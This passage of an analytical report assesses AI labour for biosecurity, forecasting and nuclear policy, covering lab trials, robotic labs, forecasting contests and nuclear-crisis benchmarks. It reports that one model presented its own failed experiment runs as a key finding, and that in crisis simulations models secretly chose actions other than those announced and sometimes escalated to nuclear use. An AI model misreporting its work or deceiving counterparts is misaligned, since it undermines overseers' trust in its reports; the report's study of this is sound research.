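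*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 beginners in biology on computer-based tasks. Ten had non-scientific backgrounds, and 47 had scientific training and programming experience. With AI they were about four times as accurate as without it, but they still did worse than the models did alone. This suggests that beginners don't get the full benefit of a model's ability when they have to question it and decide how to use its answers.

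Bench work also requires physical skill. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Some participants may have used AI badly, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But people who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, so heavier use wouldn't necessarily have helped.

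These results don't show how much AI would help a trained biologist. An expert already knows how to handle cells and can quickly reject bad suggestions, so might gain much more than a beginner. But some of the advice that helped the beginners would be useless to someone who already knew it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how agents also let experts test and improve far more designs than before. This wouldn't help a beginner who can't carry out even one design.

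Measuring the effect on experts would take another trial. According to METR, the main barrier to more trials is a lack of talented people, especially to run operations, rather than a lack of money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. A trial of expert teams would be harder still, because such teams are difficult to recruit and original research has no obvious measure of success.

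The trial is a good example of biosecurity research limited by a shortage of experts. Agents could help design the next one and read thousands of conversations to find bad advice, but they couldn't do much to shorten the eight weeks that participants spend in the laboratory. AI companies released four leading models during the trial, and today's models are stronger still, so its results are a poor guide to how much AI would now help a beginner.

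### Laboratories run by robots

Robots could do some of the manual work. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. They wanted a cheaper recipe for making proteins outside living cells, which is useful for developing medicines. GPT-5 designed each batch of mixtures, the robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds, the test protein cost $422 per gram, down from the previous record of $698.

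A doctoral student had set that record after testing 1,231 mixtures in four months. The robotic laboratory tested 29,527 in six months, about 16 times as many per month. OpenAI's own account puts the total at more than 36,000. But the student's recipe was at least six times cheaper than the existing ones, whereas GPT-5 improved on the student's by 40%. The number of experiments is therefore a poor measure of how much research a laboratory has done. The student wasn't necessarily the better researcher, because the later improvement may have been harder to find.

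GPT-5 was only partly responsible for the lower cost. Halfway through, staff improved two of the main ingredients and gave the model internet access, data-analysis software and the student's paper. Costs then fell sharply, which Smith and colleagues attribute to the combination of these changes. People also prepared the materials, loaded the machines, fixed solutions that didn't dissolve properly and did some of the final tests by hand, and the paper lists more than 50 authors. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) adds that the work covered only one protein and one production system, and that the laboratory still needed experienced operators.

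Each mixture was meant to react for about 20 hours, so six rounds could in theory have taken five days if the laboratory had run every mixture in a round at once. The laboratory must have spent most of the six months on things like preparing materials, waiting for machines and improving the process. More robots and staff might have shortened the project considerably. Money can therefore speed up some laboratory work, but funders would have to pay for equipment and operators as well as AI.

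*Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on a Russian technology site, describes a Swedish and British laboratory in which AI chose experiments on yeast. Its software made 1,933 predictions about how amino acids would affect yeast under chemical stress. Robots then grew the yeast for about 20 hours per experiment, with ten separate cultures for each condition. Some predictions were right, but lysine protected yeast against high levels of sugar, when the software had predicted it would make yeast more vulnerable.

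Testing all 1,933 predictions one at a time would take more than four years. A laboratory with enough equipment could test many of them at once, but a series of ten experiments, each depending on the last, would still take over eight days. People also had to prepare solutions, carry some samples between machines and check that the plans were safe.

These laboratories suit work that repeats the same few operations thousands of times. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a 2026 position paper, argues that agents are increasingly good at planning and at running structured procedures, but still struggle with delicate handling, unclear physical results and open-ended troubleshooting. The title of a magazine article by Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that robots also need people to repair them. Work on dangerous pathogens would be harder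 to automate, if only because it needs a licensed laboratory.

### Reading papers and checking customers

Much defensive work doesn't need a laboratory. When a new outbreak begins, for example, researchers search thousands of papers for facts such as how quickly the disease spreads. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes an AI system that did this for several high-priority pathogens. On average, for each pathogen, it checked the titles and summaries of 9,132 papers, read 1,102 in full and extracted data from 395. This took 20 hours, compared with an estimated 385 hours of human work. The researchers concluded that the system could save a lot of time but couldn't replace expert judgement, and recommended using it to speed up reviews led by people.

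AI could also help DNA companies decide whether to fill a suspicious order. If an order resembles a dangerous sequence, somebody should find out who the customer is and why they want it. Acelas says in *AI to screen DNA orders*, a funding application for work on this problem, that one flagged order can take trained staff several hours. A 2015 report estimated that this follow-up accounted for 87% of the time spent on screening orders.

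If that is still true, the savings could be large. If agents did all of the follow-up and people spent six minutes checking each hour of work the agents replaced, the formula for how much more a fixed staff can do implies that a company could screen about 4.6 times as many orders. If checking took half an hour, the figure would be only 1.8. The agents would probably do less than 87% of the work, since somebody may have to call the customer, and a company should be slow to trust them with a decision that could put a dangerous sequence in the wrong hands. But many companies have to do this repetitive work, and a tool for it is cheap to develop. Acelas asked for $48,000 and had raised $26,000.

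### Speeding up an early warning

SecureBio, the non-profit where most of the ABC-Bench team works, looks for new pathogens in sewage and nasal swabs without having to specify in advance which ones. Its system takes 14 days to get from a sample to a usable result. The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million to reduce that to three days, collect samples in more places and test the system further.

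If infections doubled every four days, they would increase nearly sevenfold in the 11 days between the faster system's warning and the slower one's.

The table shows where the time might go. The totals of 14 and three days are real, but the figures for each step are invented.

| Step | Days now | Days if AI did all the data work instantly | One way to reach three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and transporting samples | 3 | 3 | 1 |
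| Preparing samples for sequencing | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Sequencing | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Processing the data | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Investigating anything suspicious | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 3 |

In this example, even perfect AI analysis would save only four days. SecureBio expects most of its real improvement to come from operations, including better transport, automated sample preparation and a data system that can use many computers at once. Coding agents could help with the data system. SecureBio already uses AI to analyse suspicious sequences, and its programmers had earlier cut the running time of one detection step from hours to a few minutes.

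Other parts of the project need people and supplies. In 2025, four field workers were collecting between 300 and 800 swabs a week, according to SecureBio (2025). SecureBio plans to expand to three more cities, and AI can't collect the swabs. SecureBio's laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week, but it has been running well below that because the disposable parts used in sequencing are expensive. A donor could relieve this constraint today by paying for the parts. More AI labour would only help the laboratory analyse data that it can't afford to collect.

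IFP, an American think tank, points out that sequencing on a national scale needs a large supply of samples as well as steady funding. Government programmes already collect many of the most useful samples, such as swabs from international travellers. A private funder could pay to sequence them, but only if the government agreed to share them.

Agents may not be ready to take over the analysis either. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Pathogen Genomic Surveillance* tested 16 combinations of models and software on 100 problems with realistic sequencing data. Each combination solved between about 14% and 50% of the problems. They averaged 35% on characterising signs of genetic engineering, but only 20% on finding an anomaly without being told what to look for, which is the purpose of an early-warning system.

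The agents usually picked sensible tools but then made poor scientific choices, such as comparing the data with the wrong reference sequence or setting the wrong threshold. A busy laboratory would most like to hand over these judgements. The score of 20% is hard to interpret because no group of trained analysts took the same test, and they might find it hard too. For now, SecureBio would be wise to have people check what an agent dismisses as well as what it flags.

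### From a warning to a vaccine

Once a new pathogen has been identified, AI can help design a vaccine very quickly. One step is designing the protein that teaches the immune system to recognise the virus. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, says in *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design* that this step took three months for Lassa virus and three weeks for the related Junín virus. It now has designs for 15 viruses in the same family and expects to be able to produce one for a new member in days or hours.

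The improvement came partly from AI and partly from what the designers had learned about Lassa, which let them work faster on Junín. A virus from an unfamiliar family might take longer. Paying for research on more virus families before an outbreak is therefore one way to make AI labour more useful during the outbreak.

CEPI wants the world to be able to develop a pandemic vaccine in 100 days. If design took three weeks of that time, reducing it to a day would save 20 days, but the other steps would still take about 80. Researchers must make the vaccine, test it in animals and people, and wait to see whether it produces an immune response and whether anyone falls ill. A trial that follows people for a month takes a month, however quickly AI analyses the results. Lucera (2026), CEPI's director of strategy, also notes in *From pandemic to preparedness* that the 100 days begin only after somebody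 has detected and characterised the threat, so a two-week delay in detection would be added to the 100 days.

*LipoAgent* (2026) is a small example of how, once AI speeds up one step of research, the slower steps soon take up most of the time. Its AI agents search for useful lipids, the fatty molecules that some vaccines use to carry their contents into cells. The agents assessed 10,024 candidates in about 23 hours and picked the best ten, which take about ten days to make in a laboratory. The researchers calculate that the system saves 99.89% of the time needed to make and test every candidate, but no laboratory would have tried to make all 10,024. Making the search instantaneous would shorten the whole process by about 9%, whereas a second chemist working in parallel might shorten it by almost half.

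Manufacturing capacity takes longer to expand than a team of chemists does. Pharma Manufacturing's *AI seen as key to success of CEPI’s regional vaccine manufacturing strategy* reports that CEPI has an arrangement with Samsung Biologics that could provide up to 50 million doses in a pandemic, or about one for every 160 people in the world. Agents might increase each factory's output, but people still have to build and equip the factories, train their staff and keep them ready between outbreaks.

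Partly for these reasons, SecureBio calls the development of new vaccines and drugs "extremely expensive and unacceptably slow" and puts more emphasis on physical protection. Respirators, for instance, can block a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. AI might help design a cheaper respirator, and engineers could test a prototype within days. But a stockpile of 100 million would need materials, factory time and warehouses, and a funder would have to pay for most of these before an outbreak.

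## Tests of AI judgement in forecasting, policy and nuclear crises

People who doubt that AI can replace policy experts usually point out that the work depends on judgement, such as deciding how far to trust an intelligence report, which of twenty risks deserves attention this year, or how a rival government will react to a warning. No computer can score most of those decisions, so it is hard to say how good AI or the experts are at them. Forecasting is the main exception, because a forecaster gives the probability of an event and within weeks or months we learn whether it happened.

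### Forecasting contests

An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude with extra software that takes it through a long research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the result as much like any other AI, but slower and more expensive because it does more work. AI forecasters are compared with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction.

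An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The cup is run by the forecasting platform Metaculus and is open to both people and AI systems. AI systems held five of the top ten places on 20 August, so the strong performance was not limited to one system. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, still compares such results to exhibition matches. This caution is more credible because De Neufville works with a company that builds one of the systems. Luck also tends to contribute to the winner's result when a contest has many entrants.

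Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. To choose the bots, Metaculus looks at how they did on other questions, which stops it from picking the ones that got lucky on the shared ones. If the event happens, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

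If it doesn't happen, the formula uses the probability each team gave that it wouldn't happen. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column below converts each average into an example in which the professionals gave a 50% chance to something that then happened.

| Round | Bots' average score | Chance the bots would have given, if the professionals said 50% |
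|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was tiny. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. That doesn't prove they are equally good. The spring result, from 99 questions, was compatible with anything from a professional lead of almost five points to a bot lead of more than two. In spring, though, each question was open to the bots for only an hour and a half, while the professionals had three days and could discuss it with each other.

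The best people still forecast better than the best single bots, though four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten. A funder who bought and combined forecasts from every bot would have wasted most of the money and got a worse answer. Metaculus could avoid this because it had scored every bot on other questions, but an AI system that writes policy advice has no comparable record of scores.

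In a second comparison, ForecastBench, AI also performs about as well as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions from prediction platforms. The institute considers these a better test of human-like judgement than its other questions, which are about data such as share prices. But it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has had to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

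Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects strongly to this in *Not So Fast*. It says that the people in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams, and that they hardly updated their forecasts. It also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. The firm also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on American interest rates. Ahead of a rate cut in September 2025, the superforecasters were certain it would come, while the AI's estimate dipped below 90% before catching up.

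The complaint about old human forecasts is fair but doesn't apply to Metaculus, whose professionals answer new questions every round. One correct forecast of 100% is weak evidence of good judgement, since somebody who is often that certain will eventually be badly wrong. The point about copying may be the most important for nuclear policy. A funder doesn't need to care whether a good forecast was copied, but few questions about crisis channels or treaty inspections have a busy market to copy from.

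### What the questions leave out

The organisers of a forecasting contest choose the questions. In spring, Metaculus asked how many cars Tesla would deliver and what petrol would cost in April. Some questions were about nuclear risks or pandemics, but all of them were about events that would be settled by May. These contests don't test whether entrants can notice a question that nobody has asked, which is often how policy specialists do their most valuable work. In 1981, for example, Pentagon staffers found that the nuclear war plans didn't match the official guidance.

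Forecasting records also provide very little evidence of how well someone predicts rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of a nuclear attack is 1% a year, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. By Metaculus's formula, the second forecaster gains 0.9 points on the first in every year without an attack, and loses 230 points in a year with one. There is about a 60% chance that fifty years will pass without an attack, in which case the worse forecaster would finish their career with the better record. Catastrophic-risk funders care most about these events, and they will not learn from any contest in time whether an AI system is good at predicting them.

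Policymakers also want to know what would happen if they took a particular action. This calls for conditional questions, which are about how likely one event is if another occurs. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Researchers Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions and expected it to catch up gradually.

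Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Two states with a crisis hotline may be less likely to go to war than two without one, but perhaps only because states on better terms are more willing to set one up. A government deciding whether to propose a hotline needs to know what the hotline itself would change. In principle, an AI forecaster could estimate this by forecasting the risk of war under every combination of the other factors that matter. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to forecast one by one but not for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, though according to Alexander nobody has studied how well it works.

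The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use *Freeciv*, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test whether AI can tell causes from coincidences in the game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and see what difference it makes. Applying the results to real governments would require a further argument that the skill carries over.

Both human and AI superforecasters keep underestimating how fast AI will improve. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, that year. AI solved one before the year ended. This record matters for AI safety, the field where AI labour looks most useful, because anyone who plans safety research has to judge what AI will be able to do in two or three years.

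Finally, de Neufville argues that decision-makers can do little with the probability of a single outcome, because they need to know why it is likely and what would change it. AI may eventually be better than people at providing this. Hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, so hardly anyone asks them thirty follow-up questions, but an official could ask an AI system that many in an afternoon.

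### AI on a research group's own work

Epoch AI has tested a wider range of judgements by giving models the sort of work its own employees do, such as planning research projects, analysing data and drafting short articles. It marks the results against a list of what it would expect from an employee. These tasks are much closer to think-tank work than forecasting is.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard on any task in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index. A funder who chose a model for policy research by its benchmark scores could easily have bought the wrong one.

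The models were weak at several skills a research lead needs. They tended to recycle existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify their most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This last fault is a particular problem for a funder who wants to ask an agent for fifty reports and have the same model choose the best, because a model that can't identify why a human report is better may not choose well among its own.

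An earlier round of tests, with 11 tasks for six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), shows how a hurried reader can miss such faults. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports this case and also found that models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on tasks that called for judgement. Claude Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart despite being given many examples of Epoch's.

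The leading models scored 65% in October. They may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so the score doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. Somebody would have had to read each piece closely to find what was wrong, and might have had to repeat much of the work in the process.

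The results may make AI look slightly worse than it is, for two reasons. Epoch had removed a basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do lowers their scores. In November, two Claude models also did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre, though they fell short of an employee. The top score rose by 17 points between the two rounds, which were less than a month apart. Some of the rise may come from changes to the test, but its speed suggests that the limits on what models can do are not fixed.

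### Few blind tests of policy advice

An obvious test of AI on policy would be to give experts and AI systems the same questions, remove the names from their reports, and ask other experts which reports they would rather act on. Very few researchers seem to have done this in 2025 or 2026, and there may be no good published example in nuclear policy or biosecurity. Experts reviewed the two research papers that agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues, but the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them.

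A test like this could cost less than a sixth as much as the $1.9 million trial of novices in the laboratory, and it would need no laboratory work. Suppose a funder chose 100 policy questions and paid a specialist $150 an hour to spend two eight-hour days on each. The human reports would cost $240,000. Paying three other specialists to each spend an hour comparing each pair of reports would add $45,000, and the AI reports would cost little in comparison. If the judges preferred the AI report in half of the pairs, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. However, the test would take about 1,900 hours of experts' time, which may be why nobody has done it.

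The result would also be easy to misread. Cotra pointed out that developers can train models to write white papers that readers like, so judges might prefer the AI's reports for their clarity and miss that the advice was bad. To guard against this, the organisers could plant errors in the background documents and count how many each author noticed. They could also require every report to include a few predictions that could be checked within a year. Neither test would show whether the main recommendation was right, but an author who missed the errors and made poor predictions would probably be a bad adviser.

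### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers have done much more work on what AI would choose in a nuclear crisis. The largest recent study is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied which country was making the decision. In the crisis scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

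In these crises, the models chose a nuclear option between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model, and most of these choices were threats. The Chinese model GLM-4.7 had the highest rate, threatening nuclear force in 22% of its answers and recommending its use in only about 1%. Calling a model a hawk or a dove leaves out a lot, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%) but also the most likely to recommend nuclear use (1.9%).

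The models were also inconsistent. When they answered the same crisis question five times, with only the order of the options changed, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when North Korea was making the decision. That might be sensible, since states differ in their position and their alternatives, but the benchmark has no correct answers to check it against. Three of the models became more likely to choose a nuclear option when added sentences described the state's survival as at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

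The models were much more alike on the benchmark's other nuclear decisions. Eight models make 28 pairs to compare.

| Decision | Scenarios | Pairs of models that clearly differed, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| How far to escalate in a crisis | 76 | 27 |
| Whether to cooperate with an arms control agreement | 25 | 10 |
| How strongly to oppose another state's nuclear programme | 25 | 5 |
| Whether to seek nuclear weapons | 25 | 0 |

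An analyst who asks a second model is likely to get a different answer about a crisis, but may get the same answer about whether a state should seek nuclear weapons. This contrast is partly statistical, because there were three times as many crisis scenarios, which makes small disagreements easier to detect.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated crises. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was unintended.

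The models bluffed and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side give way. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen, and no model made a concession or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. Claude won every open-ended game against a rival but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. Each model played only 12 games against its rivals, so these percentages could easily shift with more games. But a model that looked passive in a test without a deadline could clearly behave quite differently with one.

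Two studies from 2024 had already found similar problems. According to Jensen and colleagues, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries, and most of them escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no reliable pattern. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on what to do but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. These models are long out of date, but the comparison with experts is still useful because without one it is hard to know whether recommending nuclear threats in 8% or 23% of crises is unusual.

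### Leaders and research assistants

These studies test models as leaders, or as advisers who must pick one option, but hardly anyone proposes using them as leaders. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A funder buying AI labour for nuclear policy would want agents to search archives, estimate stockpiles from open sources, or calculate how many hidden weapons an inspection scheme would find. A model could do these tasks well even if it made terrible decisions as a leader.

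The results matter more when an agent's research involves choices that the reader doesn't see. An agent asked for a paper on how to respond to a missile test chooses which options to list, in what order, and how much space to give each. If a few alarming sentences in the request can change what a model recommends, they can probably also change which options it lists, and an official who reads only the finished paper would have no way to notice.

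Asking the same question five times costs little and would reveal some of this. When the answers differ, a specialist knows where to look. A bias that affects all five answers needs another check, such as changing the name of the country, removing the alarming sentences or giving the model a deadline. A think tank that uses AI could therefore use the researchers' tests for quality control. Someone would still have to decide whether a model that treats North Korea differently from France is biased or right.

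Researchers could also use simulated crises to run experiments, since nobody can rerun the real ones. They could replay one crisis a thousand times with a hotline and a thousand times without, then compare the results. Payne's games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times as much as the recorded discussions of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Such simulations would be worth running only if the models behaved like the people they stood in for. Payne accepts this, and says the simulations need checking against known patterns of human reasoning. The 2024 comparison with experts gives some cause for concern. When models acted out a discussion among team members, the conversation had a "farcical harmony", and it made no significant difference whether the players were supposed to be pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Newer models may well be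 better, but until somebody repeats the comparison, funders may mainly learn about the model from these simulations, rather than about how people would behave in a crisis.

### A barrier that is shrinking unevenly

In 2025, de Neufville thought that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later he thought they were close, and that judgement mattered less than he used to believe. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week. One AI forecaster read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a Metaculus question, so it didn't need an experienced person's feel for how Ethiopian elections tend to go.

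Some of the judgement in nuclear policy and biosecurity is probably of this kind. An analyst may judge by feel whether a new construction site is a missile silo because nobody has time to compare it with every known site. An agent has time to make that comparison. But an experienced negotiator's sense of what the other side will accept may come from conversations that nobody wrote down, and an agent can't make up for those by reading more.

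The forecasting results show that judgement is not a fixed barrier for AI. In little more than a year, AI went from 20 points behind professionals to almost level with them, on questions that included politics and international affairs. The results can't show whether this improvement carries over to work that isn't scored. It may in part, because a model that has learned to weigh evidence about elections has presumably learned something about weighing evidence in general. But progress on conditional questions has been slower, and Epoch had trouble with models that couldn't pick out their own best findings, which suggests that the transfer is far from complete.

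This favours funding AI forecasts and background research in all three fields now, while leaving specialists to choose the questions and decide what to recommend. This division of work will need regular testing because it could be out of date within a year. In nuclear policy, specialists may keep deciding what to recommend for longer than their skill alone would justify, because if an AI system became better than they are at advising on a crisis, there might be too few past crises on record to prove it.

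## Access to secrets, officials, laboratories and AI models

Much research on catastrophic risks requires access, meaning permission or standing that money alone doesn't give. Even an AI agent that reasoned about nuclear war as well as any specialist couldn't review a war plan without permission to read it. The best-known examples are in nuclear policy, but researchers in biosecurity and AI safety have the same problem, partly because AI companies decide who may use their models and for what.

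### Clearances and classified data

In 1981, Pentagon staffers found that the nuclear war plans didn't match the official guidance, and they had permission to see both. An AI agent could probably compare two such documents in an afternoon, but no private funder could have given it access to them.

People in the United States can get a security clearance only if a government agency or an approved contractor sponsors them for a particular job. Investigators then look into their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, which can take many months. Those who pass are still allowed to see only what the job requires. A foundation can pay a former official with a clearance, but the official can't tell the foundation what the secret documents contain.

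An analyst with a clearance can't paste a secret report into a commercial chatbot, so the model has to run on computers that the government has approved for secret material. Suppose 40% of an analyst's work involves classified documents, agents can do all the rest, and checking takes six minutes for each hour of work they replace. The analyst could then produce about 2.2 times as much as before. If agents could also do three-quarters of the classified work, the figure would be about 5.3. These numbers are invented, but permission to use AI on secret material could be worth far more to such an analyst than cheaper AI.

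Some information about biosecurity is also secret. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Participants said little public information exists about other countries' biological weapons, partly because the programmes are secretive and partly because weapons research can look much like vaccine research. They thought the US government could publish more, but somebody would first have to do a lot of work to decide what was safe to disclose.

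The workshop also left open whether foreign governments' intentions are "secrets or mysteries". If a government has decided how it would use a weapon, a spy might find out and an analyst with a clearance might read the report, but if its leaders haven't decided, there is no secret to find. Outsiders are at much less of a disadvantage on questions about undecided intentions, which probably include much of what people want to know about a future crisis.

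### Inspectors and unofficial talks

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, needs a government's approval for each inspector it sends to that country. In September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors there, a decision that better analysis could not have reversed.

New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each country 18 on-site inspections a year. Both sides stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. An AI agent can work out which ten of 100 sites inspectors should visit, but that doesn't help if they can't visit any.

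Unofficial talks depend even more on who takes part. In Track 2 talks, people such as retired officials and scientists meet privately to discuss ideas their governments aren't ready to raise. Each side has to believe that the other's participants can get a message to somebody in power and won't repeat a careless remark to a journalist. People usually earn this trust by serving in government or attending talks for many years.

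Such talks can achieve things governments can't. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The two governments had argued for years about whether such monitoring was possible. Private money paid for equipment and travel, but the project also needed Soviet scientists with enough influence to get foreigners into a closed area.

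AI agents could make these meetings more productive by translating papers, searching the records of earlier negotiations and drafting twenty versions of a proposal overnight. They could also help a small organisation prepare as thoroughly as a foreign ministry. But participants might speak less freely if they thought somebody would upload the notes to an AI company's computers. A funder who wants useful talks in 2030 should probably pay for people to meet now.

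### Finding missile silos without a clearance

Some of the most valuable nuclear research uses no secret information. In 2021 Decker Eveleth, then working with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, found about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert in commercial satellite images. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists soon found a second field. A Pentagon report later that year described China's new silo fields, which gave the outside analysts some confirmation, a rare thing in nuclear analysis.

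Besides satellite images, analysts use customs records, which can show that a company has bought equipment suited to enriching uranium, and a university's published papers, which can show who works on what. Procurement notices sometimes describe a building that the government does not want to discuss. Analysts combine these sources with photographs from state media to try to work out what the government is doing.

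AI can speed up the search. In 2017, University of Missouri researchers used image-recognition software to help people look for anti-aircraft missile sites across roughly 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. The search took 42 minutes instead of about 60 hours, with similar accuracy. The software could find only sites that resembled those in its training data, and analysts had to check its suggestions. Today's agents can do more of the related work, such as reading thousands of Chinese procurement notices.

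This part of nuclear policy suits the argument for buying AI labour quite well. Satellite images are for sale, and the consortium of nuclear funders already pays for an estimate of China's programme from open sources. But governments can interfere with the supply. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been providing. An outside group that buys directly from a company would be safer from that particular decision, but most of the leading companies need a government licence and have governments among their largest customers.

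### AI in the nuclear weapons laboratories

The US government has been installing AI models in places closed to outside analysts. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The model was for scientists at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories, which design and maintain American nuclear weapons. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network so that scientists could use the model with secret data.

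Outside groups gain little from this directly, because they can't use the machine and its users can't publish secret results. They might benefit if the laboratories published unclassified general findings about how reliable AI is on nuclear questions. Government analysts can give their agents much better evidence than a think tank can, so AI may widen the gap between people inside and outside government.

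Anthropic also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, on software that distinguishes dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In August 2025 they reported that the software was right 96% of the time in early tests. The project combined government experts' knowledge of which questions were worrying with the company's access to conversations. The software makes everyone somewhat safer, but for an independent analyst it mainly adds another filter that could block a legitimate question.

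Even a government can't always get the access to AI models it wants. Fortune (2026) describes a standoff earlier that year in which Anthropic refused to give the Department of War full access to its models.

### Licensed laboratories and dangerous pathogens

Biologists who work on the most dangerous pathogens need a high-containment laboratory, rated biosafety level 3 or 4, the two highest levels. At level 4, scientists typically wear sealed suits with their own air supply. In the United States, a laboratory that keeps regulated pathogens known as select agents must also register with the government, and its staff must pass a security check.

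Enough money can build such a laboratory, but it takes years. The US government chose a site in Kansas for a new level 4 laboratory for animal diseases in 2009 and opened it in 2023, at a cost of $1.25 billion. That is more than most funders of work on catastrophic risks could spend, and they would also need a licence and experienced staff. Paying an existing laboratory to run an experiment is much cheaper, but the laboratory must have room and agree that the work is worth doing.

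A lot of defensive research can be done without a licence to handle dangerous pathogens. Engineers can test a respirator with harmless particles, and the beginners in the Active Site trial made a virus that couldn't hurt anyone. SecureBio looks for pathogens in sewage without growing them. Laboratory licences therefore limit a much smaller share of the work in biosecurity than security clearances do in nuclear policy. They matter most for vaccines and drugs, because researchers eventually have to test these against the real pathogen.

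### Biology questions that AI refuses to answer

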